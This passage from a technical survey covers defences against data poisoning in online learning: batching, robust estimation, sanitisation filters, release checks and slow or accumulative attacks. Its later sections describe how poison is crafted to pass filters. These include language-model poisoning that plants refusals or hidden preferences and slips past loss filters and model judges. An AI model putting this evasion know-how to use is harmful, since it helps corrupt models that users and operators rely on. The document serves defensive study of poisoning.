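With the best batch length, the bound of Arora and colleagues grows in proportion to T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret. They didn't know whether a better method could close this gap. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) showed that no method can do so for bandits, apart from logarithmic factors. Its opponent fixes all the losses in advance and adds 1 to the learner's loss each time the learner changes its action. This opponent can force regret on the order of k^(1/3)·T^(2/3)/log T on any learner with k actions. An opponent with a longer memory can force at least as much, since this one needs to remember only one action.

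Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, give a simpler version of the argument. There are two actions, whose losses rise and fall together at random. The same action is always better, by T^(−1/3) per round, where T is the number of rounds. With a million rounds, the difference is 0.01 per round. A learner that stays with one action sees only the shared rise and fall, so it has to switch to find out which action is better. Detecting so small a difference takes on the order of 10,000 switches, which add 10,000 to the learner's loss. A learner that switches much less often can only guess, and loses 0.01 in about half the rounds, or 5,000 in all.

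In that version the losses can go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Dekel and colleagues fixed this with a random process that moves on many timescales, which hides the difference while staying within a narrow range. Their result describes how regret grows but is no use for predicting its size. With two actions and a million rounds, the explicit formula in the proof guarantees only that the opponent can force a regret of at least about 6.

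Dekel and colleagues also show that an opponent can force any bandit algorithm that guarantees a regret of about √T to switch actions a number of times roughly proportional to T. An operator therefore can't have both that guarantee and infrequent releases.

*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, November 2026) gives the first proof of the exact rate for switching costs, which is k^(1/3)·T^(2/3) divided by log^(2/3)(2 + T/k), as long as this is below T. Playing one action throughout each block is therefore slightly wasteful. Gan's learner switches at random moments within a block, at most four times, and gives more weight to the losses just before and after a switch, when the common rise and fall has had little time to distort the comparison. The improvement is only theoretical for now, because with two actions and a million rounds, the constant in Gan's proof gives a guarantee of about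 700,000, compared with about 40,000 for EXP3 in plain batches.

Operators often know more than a bandit learner does. A mail provider, for example, can run five filters over the same stored messages and see how each would have classified them. If the only added difficulty is a penalty for switching actions, this full feedback brings regret back down to about √T. But Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that an opponent who remembers two earlier actions can still force a regret of order T^(2/3), at least when losses may drift outside a fixed range. Their opponent makes each loss depend only on the learner's previous two actions. Every current action then has the same loss, so the learner gains nothing from seeing all their losses. Similarly, replaying last week's mail through a different filter doesn't show what spammers would have sent if that filter had been live.

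### Corrupted feedback and learning in epochs

In all these results the learner sees its true losses, whereas a poisoner falsifies them. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) studies a bandit problem closer to poisoning, motivated by click fraud and fake reviews. Each of K actions has a fixed but unknown average reward. In every round an attacker sees the randomly drawn rewards and may change them before the learner chooses an action and sees its reward. The attacker can take the learner's past choices into account. The total corruption C is the largest change to any action's reward in each round, summed over all rounds. Regret is the shortfall in true average reward compared with the best action.

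Common bandit algorithms discard actions that look bad, or almost stop trying them. A little corruption at the right time can make such an algorithm drop the best action and lose some reward in almost every later round, so the total loss can be far larger than the corruption that caused it.

The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues, called BARBAR, works in batches called epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last when there is no corruption. At the end of an epoch, it estimates how far each action falls short of the best one, using data from that epoch alone. If the estimated shortfall is Δ, the algorithm tries that action a number of times proportional to 1/Δ² in the next epoch, so it tries actions that look bad less often but never stops trying them.

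With high probability, the regret is at most on the order of

K·C + Σ (log T)/Δᵢ

apart from a further logarithmic factor, where Δᵢ is the true shortfall of action i and the sum covers every action except the best. The second part is roughly what a good algorithm would lose without an attacker. The attack adds a cost proportional to the corruption, whereas in the earlier algorithm that Gupta and colleagues set out to improve, corruption multiplied the whole loss.

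Epochs keep corruption from compounding in two ways. Within an epoch of N rounds, corruption totalling C′ can shift an estimated average by at most about 2C′/N, so a long epoch dilutes it. The next epoch then starts its averages from scratch. Some influence survives, because an action the attacker has made look bad gets fewer trials, which makes its next estimate less reliable. But in the proof, this influence shrinks by a factor of eight with each epoch, while the number of rounds it can affect grows by a factor of four. The harm from one burst of corruption therefore halves from epoch to epoch, and the total stays proportional to the size of the burst. Anyone who knows C beforehand can do better by making every epoch longer than C. The estimates then remain accurate enough even if all the corruption falls in one epoch, and the factor K disappears.

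Without that knowledge, the factor K in BARBAR's bound arises because the length of each epoch depends on the estimates from the previous one. An attacker can spend a whole epoch making the best action look worthless, so that all K actions seem equally good. BARBAR then runs an epoch about K times as long as usual, in which it tries every bad action about C times. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) prevents this by fixing the epoch lengths in advance and giving the spare rounds to the action that did best in the previous epoch. This reduces the corruption term in the regret bound from K·C to C. The same reasoning favours releasing models on fixed dates over releasing them whenever incoming data seems to call for it, because an attacker who can influence the data could then also influence the timing of releases.

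However, corruption does more harm when the learner updates less often. Hu and Chen also give a bound for learners limited to M batches, which multiplies C by T^(1/(M+3)). Over a million rounds, this factor is about 3 with nine batches and 10 with three batches. These are upper limits, so the real penalty may be smaller.

Learning in epochs has also been applied to reinforcement learning, where actions affect future situations as well as immediate rewards. The learner in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) collects data for a whole epoch and then makes one update from a robust estimate, on the grounds that an update from a single observation is noisier and easier to corrupt.

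No schedule can reduce the harm from corruption below the order of C. Gupta and colleagues prove this with two actions, one always worth 1 and the other always worth 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the attacker swaps their rewards with probability 1/2, so the actions look identical and the learner can only guess. For a service under constant attack, C keeps growing with traffic. If an attacker can fully reverse 5% of all feedback, C is about 50,000 over a million rounds. Epochs keep the harm proportional to the amount of poison, but to reduce it further the operator has to remove some of the poison.

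### Where the theory departs from data poisoning

The opponent in the batching theorem reacts to the learner's actions by raising or lowering the loss from those actions. A data poisoner supplies the evidence the model learns from, which the theorem assumes is true. If spammers report spam as legitimate mail and the provider measures its loss by those reports, the guarantee applies to the reported loss, which can be low while users' inboxes fill with spam. BARBAR allows for false feedback, but it chooses from a short list of actions whose true average rewards never change. Neither result covers a neural network that retrains on all incoming data.

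Bounded memory is a strong assumption too. The theorem measures memory, m, in rounds. Suppose a service handles a million messages a year and its attackers take about three and a half days to adjust to a new filter. Then m is around 10,000, and even with the best batch length the bound is about 470,000, nearly half the largest possible loss. It may be more natural to measure memory in released models. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), the opponent responds to the learner's last m policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions that stays in place for a whole episode. Once the learner has kept one policy for m episodes, the opponent's response stops changing.

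Some effects, such as a stock of hijacked accounts that grows while a weak filter is live, do not fade after a fixed number of rounds. Bhatia and Sridharan (2020), in *Online learning with dynamics*, model such cases with a state that the learner's choices alter, and bounded memory is a special case. They show that low policy regret is possible if the set of policies is not too rich and a suitable learner's actual losses stay close to those its current policy would have incurred if used from the start. They assume that the learner knows how the state changes and sees the opponent's moves afterwards, but few operators have this information.

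The benchmark in the batching theorem is a single action played throughout. Arora and colleagues extend the theorem to a benchmark that changes s times, which adds at most s·τ to the bound and requires an algorithm that can follow such changes. With either benchmark, low policy regret means only that the learner did nearly as well as the best alternative it was compared with. If spammers can beat every filter on the provider's list, spam still gets through even when the provider has no policy regret.

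## Screening each batch before the model learns from it

Batching and infrequent releases restrict how an attacker can use poisoned data, but the data still reaches the model unless sanitisation removes it. An operator can screen for some poison as each item arrives, and collecting items in a batch also lets the operator compare them with one another.

Suppose a learner estimates the average of values drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attacker controls 5% of the values and sets each of them to 10, which raises the average by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The estimate settles around 0.5 whether the learner updates on one value at a time or on the averages of batches of 1,000, so batching alone does not reduce the error in this example.

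With a whole batch, however, the operator can use the median, or middle value, instead of the average. Because the poisoned values all lie at the top, the median of a large batch moves only to about 0.07, the point below which 50/95 of the honest values lie. It stays there even if the attacker sends values of 1,000 instead of 10, which would raise the average by 50. Batching helps here because the operator can screen the values together. A learner that takes items singly can approximate a median by moving a small fixed distance up or down for each one, but it cannot detect that 50 values out of 1,000 are identical.

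On honest data, the median is noisier than the average, so the operator needs about 57% more data for the same precision. The median also needs large batches, because in a batch of 100, chance alone typically moves it by about 0.13, twice as far as the attacker does.

### When the attacker chooses the timing

The median resists poisoning only while the poisoned values are a minority of the batch. If the attacker concentrates them in a timed burst, a robust estimate from small batches can be worse than no protection. Suppose the attacker can still replace only 5% of the data, or 500 values out of 10,000, but can choose which ones. In a batch of 100, 51 poisoned values form a majority, so the attacker can set the median of nine batches to any value. If that value is 10, the average of all 100 batch medians is around 0.9, compared with 0.5 for an operator who simply averages all the data.

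With batches of 2,000, the attacker's 500 values cannot form a majority in any batch. Putting them all into one batch moves its median by 0.43 and leaves the other four batches clean. In general, an attacker cannot form a majority in a batch that holds more than twice as many items as the attacker can place in it, but operators rarely know how many that is. Operators who close batches at fixed intervals are most exposed when honest users send little.

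The operator could also collect all 10,000 values first and then draw batches of 100 from them at random. Each batch would contain about five poisoned values, and a poisoned majority would be practically impossible. But the operator would have to wait for the whole pool to fill, so this would take as long as using one very large batch.

*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) raises the same problem for models that learn from a series of datasets. Most standard filters rely on only a small fraction of the training data being poisoned, which is not the case if an attacker poisons one whole dataset.

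In that situation the operator has to compare batches with each other. The size of the change a batch makes to the model can be a misleading test, because a clean batch also causes a large change when it corrects damage from an earlier attack. The verification step in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* deals with this by combining the two latest updates so that the influence of everything before them cancels out. If the resulting score is far above its recent average, the operator discards both updates, since it is not clear from the score which of the two datasets was poisoned. In tests on two image collections, each split into 100 datasets, the method flagged all ten poisoned ones.

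The method's guarantee covers only infrequent attacks. It limits the error from K poisoned datasets out of T to an amount proportional to K²/T. The paper proves that no method of the kind it studies, which penalises large changes to the model, can guarantee convergence if an attacker shifts a constant share of the datasets. The attacker's shift can be statistically identical to a real change in the world.

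### The main filters

Filters differ in what they measure and in how much other data they need. In the table below, x is an item's features as a list of numbers, y is its label, and μ with a subscript is the centre of a class, the average of all items with that label.

| Filter | What it rejects | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Norm limit | Items whose length ‖x‖ exceeds a limit R | Nothing else; works on single items |
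| Trusted labeller | The sender's label, which a person or program replaces | A labeller; works on single items |
| Distance to class centre | Items for which ‖x − μ_y‖ exceeds a threshold τ | Class centres, from a batch or a reference set |
| Slab | Items for which \|(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)\| exceeds τ | Class centres, from a batch or a reference set |
| Loss | Items that a model trained on the whole batch fits badly | A batch |
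| Nearest neighbours | Items far from their k-th nearest neighbour | A batch |
| Limit per contributor | Items beyond one sender's quota | Sender identities and counts over a period |
| Reject on negative impact | Items that reduce accuracy on trusted data | A trusted set; tests items singly |

The slab filter measures an item's distance from its class centre only along the line between the two class centres. Suppose the centres lie at +2 and −2 on a horizontal axis. A positive item five units directly above the positive centre has a slab score of zero, because its height doesn't indicate its class. An item at −1 with a positive label is only three units from its centre, but its slab score is 12, which is that distance multiplied by the four units between the centres. The second item is more dangerous to a classifier, and the slab filter is designed to catch it.

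A limit on items per account works without examining their content. If each account can submit at most five items to a batch of 2,000, an attacker needs 201 accounts to supply a majority of the batch.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, proposed rejecting training items based on their measured effect. They attacked SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, assuming that an organisation retrains it periodically, for example weekly. Their "dictionary attack" uses spam emails containing a huge number of ordinary words. After learning from them, the filter treats those words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. With 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000, the most effective practical version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages.

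Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each new email as follows:

1. Draw 20 training emails and 50 validation emails from the existing pool.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Compare how many validation emails each filter gets right.
4. Repeat with five different draws, and reject the email if it does too much damage on average.

The tiny training set makes each email's effect easier to detect, since one email among 21 has far more influence than one among 10,000. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. In a small test with 120 ordinary spam messages, a threshold between these two values flagged every attack email and no ordinary spam.

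The method failed against a "focused attack", in which the attacker tries to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid, by sending spam containing words likely to appear in it. The test does not detect the damage because the targeted email is not in the validation set. Because the method tests emails one at a time, an attacker could also evade it by spreading the harm over many emails, each with an effect below the threshold.

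### What a fixed filter can stop

Wang and colleagues analysed filters that the attacker knows but cannot influence, because the operator sets them using clean data. The learner is a linear classifier that updates after each item that passes the filter. The attacker aims for a target model and sends only items that the filter accepts.

A norm limit gives little protection in this setting. It restricts an item's size but not its direction, so the attacker can always push the model straight towards the target. Each poisoned item closes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. To come within ε of a target model of size λ, the attacker needs at most about

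C · log(λ/ε)

items, where C is a constant. If each item closes a tenth of the remaining distance, 44 items leave 1% of it and 88 items leave 0.01%. Making the result a hundred times more precise only doubles the work. A stricter limit increases C, roughly in proportion to 1/(ηR) when R is small, but it also excludes honest data.

Other filters can do better, depending on which directions they allow. For this learner, an item x labelled negative has the same effect as −x labelled positive, so we can replace each negative item x with −x and treat every item as positive. Each update then moves the model in the direction of its item. This gives three regimes.

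In the easy regime, the filter accepts all sufficiently small items in the direction from the model to the target, so the attacker succeeds as quickly as against a norm limit. In the hard regime, the accepted items lie in a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) with no point in that direction. The model's total change is a sum of accepted items with positive weights, so no number of them can move the model to the target.

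The intermediate regime covers filters that accept some items in the direction the attacker wants but none close to zero. Attacks on these filters range from fast to impossible. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is a single number, which the attacker wants to move from 0.5 to 1. An attacker who can choose any value needs only one item, of about 1.63. If the filter accepts only the value 10, the attacker needs at least eight items, and if it accepts only 20, at least 551, because the model already classifies such large items confidently and barely changes. If the filter accepts only 2.5, the first item moves the model too far, to 1.06, and no later item can bring it back.

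The conditions for the easy and hard regimes are as follows:

| Filter | Easy for the attacker | Impossible for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Norm limit | Always | Never |
| Trusted labeller | The labeller gives small items in the target's direction the label the attacker needs | The labels confine accepted items to a convex region without that direction |
| Distance to class centre | τ is larger than the distance from the origin to the nearer centre | Both centres lie on the wrong side for the attacker, and τ is too small to reach across |
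| Slab | The accepted range of either class includes the origin | Neither range includes it, and the attacker must push the model against the direction that separates the classes |

The origin is the point where all features are zero. Wang and colleagues centred their data, so the origin lies on the line between the two class centres. The two filters that use class centres therefore become easy to beat once they are loose enough to accept items that lie between the classes.

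Experiments on breast cancer measurements, images of handwritten digits, images of bags and sandals, and IMDB film reviews broadly agreed with the theory. The attacker added between 80 and 200 items at the end of the stream, aiming for a model that gives the opposite of every correct answer. The norm limit was the weakest filter and the slab the strongest. The slab stayed in the hard regime even when it was loose enough to keep 70% to 80% of the clean items. Wang and colleagues did not test a trusted labeller because they lacked suitable labelling functions.

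They also tested an attacker who supplied 10% of the stream at random positions and wanted to cause errors throughout. The results depended on the difficulty of the task as well as the filter. The breast cancer data has only nine features, so training on clean items quickly corrected the damage. The film reviews have 100 features and are harder to learn, and with weak filters the attacker caused more errors than the number of poisoned items sent. Two proofs show how much the task can matter when a learner is protected only by a norm limit and receives one poisoned item for every ten clean ones. The attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of clean items in a task with one feature, but can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million in a task with 10,000 features, each relevant to only a few items.

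Error was usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean data. A stricter filter discarded too much useful data. This learner updates after every item, so the results support sanitisation but do not test batching. They show that an operator who already has clean class centres can screen items one by one.

### Poison designed to pass the filter

Many early tests of filters used attacks that were not designed to evade them. In *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses* (2021, first circulated in 2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang confirmed that common filters stopped all the existing attacks they tried. They then designed attacks to pass five filters at once: distance to class centre, slab, loss, nearest neighbours, and one that rejects items outside the data's main patterns of variation.

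In their experiments, the defender used a filter to remove the most suspicious 5% of each class from a complete dataset, then trained a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker knew the clean data and the training method, and added poisoned items equal to 3% of the clean data. The error rose substantially with all five filters tested. With the best filter, it rose from 3% to 24% on Enron, a collection of spam and legitimate emails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

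Two ideas made this possible. The first is to place the poisoned items close together. A nearest-neighbour filter looks for isolated items, so a tight cluster passes even if it is far from all the clean data. A model also tends to fit a cluster better than a single outlier, which lowers the poisoned items' loss and gets them past the loss filter. Clustering does little to weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues prove that, for two common linear classifiers with suitable fixed filters, two distinct points are enough to achieve the effect of any attack.

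In the second approach, the attacker first looks for model parameters that do badly on test data but fit the training data reasonably well. The attacker then computes poisoned items that produce roughly those parameters and stay within the filters' limits. On Enron, one such attack reached an error of 17% in 27 seconds on an ordinary processor. Attackers who did not know the test data still raised the error to 19%.

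The attacks were much less effective on two image tasks in which the classes lie far apart. They also depend on the defender training on all the data at once. Wang and colleagues adapted an attack by Koh and colleagues to a learner that updates after each item, but it failed because it didn't account for the order of the items. Attacks designed for item-by-item learning worked well, so this failure doesn't make it safer. But an operator who moves to batches faces different attacks and has to test against them.

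### Refitting the filter on poisoned data

A filter needs a reference for what normal data looks like, such as the centre of each class. If the operator recalculates those centres from each new batch, the attacker can poison the filter along with the model.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much this matters. They first considered a filter with the true class centres and derived a ceiling on the damage from any attack that passes it. If the attacker adds a fraction ε of poisoned items, the average loss after training can't exceed, up to some approximations,

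(average loss of θ on the honest data) + ε · (largest loss of θ on any item the filter accepts)

for any model θ. The operator can search for the θ that gives the lowest ceiling. This certificate covers a learner that trains on a whole screened batch, unlike the certificates for adaptive attackers described earlier.

When the filter used the true class centres, an attacker who added 30% poisoned data could not push the error above 4% on a task of distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens. When it used centres calculated from the poisoned data, the same amount of poison raised the error to about 37%. The attacker placed most of the poison at one point, which shifted the centre of its class and rotated the slab until the filter accepted items far on the wrong side. With 5% poison or less, the task stayed safe even with recalculated centres.

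A simple example shows why the amount of poison matters. Honest values again follow a standard normal distribution, and the filter accepts anything within 3 of its centre, which starts at 0. After each large batch, the operator moves the centre to the average of the accepted values. The attacker always sends the highest value that will pass. With 5% poison, the centre settles at about 0.16, hardly above the 0.15 the attacker could achieve against a fixed filter. With 40% poison, each shift lets the attacker send higher values and also excludes some honest ones, which increases the attacker's share of the accepted data. By the eighth batch, the filter rejects practically all honest data and its centre has passed 8, whereas a fixed filter would have held the average at 1.2.

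If poison is a small share of the data, refitting the filter is a lesser problem than well-designed poison. When Koh and colleagues let their attacker exploit how the filter shifts during refitting, the error on Enron rose by only a few more percentage points. The danger is greatest for small batches, where a burst of poison can easily make up 40% of the data.

The usual defence is to fit the filter on a clean reference set that outsiders can't add to. This prevents the attacker from moving the filter, but a weak filter can still let poison through. On IMDB, Steinhardt and colleagues raised the error from 12% to 23% with 3% poison, even though the filter used the true class centres. A fixed reference set also goes out of date as the world changes, and the filter then starts to reject honest data.

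Keeping the reference set clean is also hard. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) reviews defences that rely on such sets, which typically assume 100 to 10,000 verified items. It cites earlier tests of five of these defences, in which performance collapsed when less than 1% of the reference set was poisoned. For one defence, a single poisoned image among 100 was enough. Human inspection is unreliable against subtle changes, as 48 professional annotators in the same earlier work missed over 86% of poisoned items whose labels looked correct.

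Han and colleagues propose using a small verified set that includes confirmed poison as well as clean items. Their method compares each new item with this set and predicts whether it is poisoned based on the items it most resembles. They tested it on CIFAR10 against three attacks that aim to get one chosen image misclassified. In every test, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images while discarding less than 2% of the training data. The method suits an operator who holds data before use, because investigations during that time can supply confirmed examples of poison. But somebody has to identify the first examples, and they may become useless if the attacker changes methods.

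### What newer filters have changed

Work from 2025 and 2026 has produced better filters for particular kinds of data, but the main lesson from Koh and colleagues still holds. Filters do well against attacks that leave a recognisable pattern and badly against those that avoid one.

Screening worked well in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), which concerns speech recognition systems that an attacker has trained to respond to a hidden sound, such as a clap or a whistle. The filter groups similar recordings and removes the suspicious groups. In most scenarios it removed over 98% of the poison, and it never removed more than 8% of the honest data. However, a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough for the attack to succeed. In one test, removing 99% of them left 54, so even a very high removal rate may not be enough if the attacker can send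 thousands.

Older filters require the operator to decide in advance how much data to remove. *TraceGuard* (2026) instead looks for patterns shared across a whole collection of images and captions, and adjusts the amount it removes to what it finds. It suppressed diverse attacks in tests of 19 configurations. The paper lists adaptive attacks and the removal of honest data from clean collections as remaining limits. The second is a serious problem for a service that screens every batch, since most batches may contain no attack.

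Simpler statistical filters still fail. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested the loss filter on a language model that an attacker had trained to refuse certain requests. Discarding the half of the training data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half at random would. The paper suggests that the poisoned examples had a normal loss because the model already knew how to refuse.

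Attackers can also exploit a trusted labeller. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) studies malware detectors that take their training labels from antivirus software. The attack exploits differences between what the antivirus software and the detector treat as malicious, so the attacker doesn't need to falsify any labels. The poisoned files are valid programs that resemble normal ones. Removing the most suspicious 5% of each class gave limited protection, as did the other defences tested, and the paper reports average attack success rates between 82% and 87%.

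*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge to data filtering. The researchers instructed a language model to love a particular country, person or religion, had it write short answers to ordinary questions, and then deleted every answer that referred to that subject. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. Word-frequency filters and a language model acting as a judge caught at most 6% of the poisoned answers, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. Similar filters caught every poisoned item in a standard attack that used a conspicuous trigger word.

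In the main tests, however, all of the training data was poisoned, and the strength of the attack depended on the share that was poisoned. A user who contributes a few items to each batch is therefore much less dangerous than these results might suggest. The results matter more for an operator who buys or generates a whole dataset from one source. Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing the trained model as well as filtering the data, though their own audits often missed the attack when the preference appeared only in response to a trigger.

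## Checking an updated model before release, and attacks that move slowly

No filter keeps out all poisoned data, so an operator also has reason to test the trained model. A learner that updates itself in live use leaves no time for this. If updates are released at intervals, the operator can test the updated copy, called the candidate, while the old version stays in service.

### What a separate release makes possible

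Bursztein, writing in 2018 about Google's experience with attacks such as the Gmail campaigns, recommends building a "golden dataset" that a new classifier must predict accurately before launch. Ideally it contains a curated mix of attacks and normal content. He also recommends measuring how much the candidate differs from the previous version, and mentions three ways to do so:

- **Dark launch:** both models process the same live traffic, but only the old model's decisions take effect.
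- **A/B test:** the candidate makes the real decisions for a small fraction of the traffic.
- **Backtest:** both models process stored traffic from the past.

The golden dataset comes with correct answers, so it shows whether the candidate has become worse. A dark launch shows only that the two models differ. If they disagree on 2% of a million messages, the operator can't tell from the 20,000 disagreements alone whether the candidate has improved or somebody has poisoned it, but people can read a random 200 of them. If the candidate is wrong on 150 of those, the operator has good reason to stop the release.

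A dark launch also gives attackers no feedback on the candidate model, since its decisions never take effect. This fits Bursztein's advice to give spammers who probe a filter with test messages as little feedback as possible, and to delay it as long as possible.

Separate releases also give the operator earlier versions to restore. A learner that overwrites its own parameters has none unless the operator saves copies. Restoring an old version is quick, but it undoes everything the model has learned from clean data since that version. To recover that learning, the operator has to retrain on the stored data without the poison. If nobody has identified the poison, the model will learn from it again in the next training run.

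Outside spam filtering, the company behind the code editor Cursor also tests its models before release (see "Language models that learn from their users").

The test data must come from outside the stream that attackers can reach. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, for example, the operator could check the model only on data held out from the poisoned dataset. Accuracy on this data looked reasonable, but accuracy on clean test data was much worse.

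A test set must also be large enough to reveal small losses in accuracy. If a model classifies 95% of messages correctly, its score on 1,000 random messages has a typical error of 0.7 points, so a real loss of one point can easily go unnoticed. With 10,000 messages, the typical error is 0.2 points. Because scores vary by chance, operators have to tolerate small drops, and a patient attacker can exploit that tolerance.

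### Small changes that add up

Suppose an operator accepts any candidate that scores at most one point below the previous version. An attacker who costs the model exactly one point per release passes every time:

| Release | Accuracy | Change from previous version | Change from trusted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted version | 95% | | |
| 1 | 94% | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 92% | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | 91% | −1 | −4 |
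| 10 | 85% | −1 | −10 |

After ten releases the model has lost ten points, although no check has failed. If the operator instead compares each candidate with a fixed trusted version and allows a total loss of three points, the fourth candidate fails. Going more slowly doesn't help the attacker, because the total loss can never exceed three points.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* describes a verification step that screens whole datasets. This step is also better suited to sudden attacks than to gradual ones, because an attacker who shifts each dataset only slightly causes no clear peak in the verification score.

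But a fixed standard also blocks legitimate adaptation. Suppose the test set is a year old, and 5% of its messages contain a type of payment link that once indicated fraud but now appears in ordinary invoices. A candidate that has correctly learned this change is marked wrong on those messages because their labels are out of date. Its score drops from 95% to about 90%, and the check rejects it. A limit on how many messages a candidate may classify differently from the trusted version causes the same problem, since it caps how far the model can ever adapt.

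The operator therefore has to renew the standard from time to time. The easiest way is to declare the current live model trusted, say after every ten releases. The attacker can then cause a loss of three points every ten releases instead of ten points, which slows the attack but doesn't stop it. Testing against recent messages labelled by people is safer, because the standard then moves only as far as the reviewers confirm. This requires labour at every renewal, and the reviewers must not rely on the same user reports that the attacker falsifies.

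### Gradual poisoning of a network monitor

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested a slow attack on a detector that its operator retrains every week. The detector monitors a backbone network for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The experiments used the layout of Abilene, an American research network with 12 access points and 144 flows. A flow is the traffic from one access point to another or to itself.

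The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data varies most. It treats variation in traffic along the top four directions as normal, and raises an alarm when the remaining variation exceeds a threshold. An attacker who plans to flood a flow first sends extra traffic, or "chaff", along it. In the main version of the attack, they add more chaff when the link is already busy. This increases the variation along that flow, so the retrained detector treats large swings there as normal.

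Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. When the attacker poisoned one week of training data, raising average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, could raise this to 38% with the same amount of added traffic. To make the detector miss 50% within a week, the attacker had to increase traffic by about 18%.

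In the slow version, which Rubinstein and colleagues call "Boiling Frog", the attacker increases the traffic by a fixed percentage each week. Every week the operator retrains the detector from scratch on the previous week's data, after discarding any intervals that the old detector flagged. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, a thesis that covers the same experiments, gives further results, including those for a more robust detector:

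| Weekly growth in traffic | Floods missed by the PCA detector | Floods missed by the robust detector |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Over 50% after ten weeks | Under 20% after ten weeks |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | Peaks within a few weeks, then falls |
| 15% | Over 70% after three weeks | Peaks within a few weeks, then falls |

Discarding flagged data did little to protect the PCA detector. At the slower growth rates, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff. At 15% growth it rejected much more at first, but after a month the rejection rate had fallen to the same low level. Each poisoned detector screened the training data for the next one, so this defence had the same weakness as a filter that the operator refits on poisoned data.

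The slow attack needs almost as much traffic as a fast one. Three weeks of 5% growth compound to about 16%, close to the 18% needed in a one-week attack. The slow attack's advantage is that each week differs little from the one before.

The one-week tests used real Abilene traffic, but the slow-attack tests used simulated traffic with a stable pattern. This was because the PCA detector often performed badly from one week to the next on the real data, even without an attack. Rubinstein and colleagues consider stable traffic the easy case for a detector, since it doesn't have to distinguish poisoning from legitimate changes in traffic. The results show that slow poisoning can work, but they don't reliably predict how many weeks it would take on a real network.

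The robust detector, ANTIDOTE, resists outliers by measuring variation with medians. Against the faster schedules, it rejected a growing share of the chaff as the attack continued, so its miss rate eventually fell. Without an attack, it performed only slightly worse than the PCA detector. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) had already reported that a simpler remedy, letting the detector use more directions, gives no useful protection.

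Both detectors used batches, weekly updates and sanitisation, but had no release check. A suitable check would simulate floods on every flow and count how many the new detector misses, as the researchers did in their evaluation. A fixed limit of, say, 10% missed floods per flow would have stopped the 5% schedule within three weeks. The operator would have to examine each flow separately, because if the miss rate rises from 3.67% to 50% on one flow and stays the same on the other 143, the average rises by only 0.3 percentage points.

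Retraining less often would probably delay such an attack without preventing it. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that their strategies apply to training periods of any length. If three periods are enough, switching from weekly to monthly retraining would turn a three-week attack into a three-month one, which gives the operator more time to notice it and requires the attacker to send more traffic.

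An attack can take more work if the attacker doesn't know the retraining schedule. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) studies detectors that flag false sensor readings, such as a wrong water level. As in the Abilene experiments, the operator retrains only on data that caused no alert, so only gradual changes get in. The attacker could still teach the detector to accept a particular false reading without much effect on other operations. But without knowing the schedule, the attacker has to inject the poison several times and so risks discovery more often. An operator could choose the retraining dates at random, which keeps them secret and prevents incoming data from influencing them.

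Counting false alarms is another useful check. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds on attacks against a detector that compares new data with a moving centre. Poisoning works well when the attacker is unconstrained, but the right constraints can make it arbitrarily difficult. The paper considers limits on the attacker's share of traffic and on the false alarm rate. Limiting false alarms helps because a detector whose centre has moved far towards the attacker's data starts to flag honest traffic. The operator can notice this without knowing the attacker's goal.

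### Accuracy that holds until the last update

A slow attack can reduce accuracy suddenly. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) designed an attack that first makes the model fragile and then breaks it in a single step. They trained the neural network ResNet18 on CIFAR10 images for 20,000 clean updates. The attacker then manipulated 1,000 updates while accuracy stayed close to its earlier level. One further update, on a batch of clean images, reduced accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%.

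The preparation exploits the way a gradient step works. With learning rate η, one step on a batch S changes the loss on test data by approximately

−η · ∇L(test data; θ) · ∇L(S; θ)

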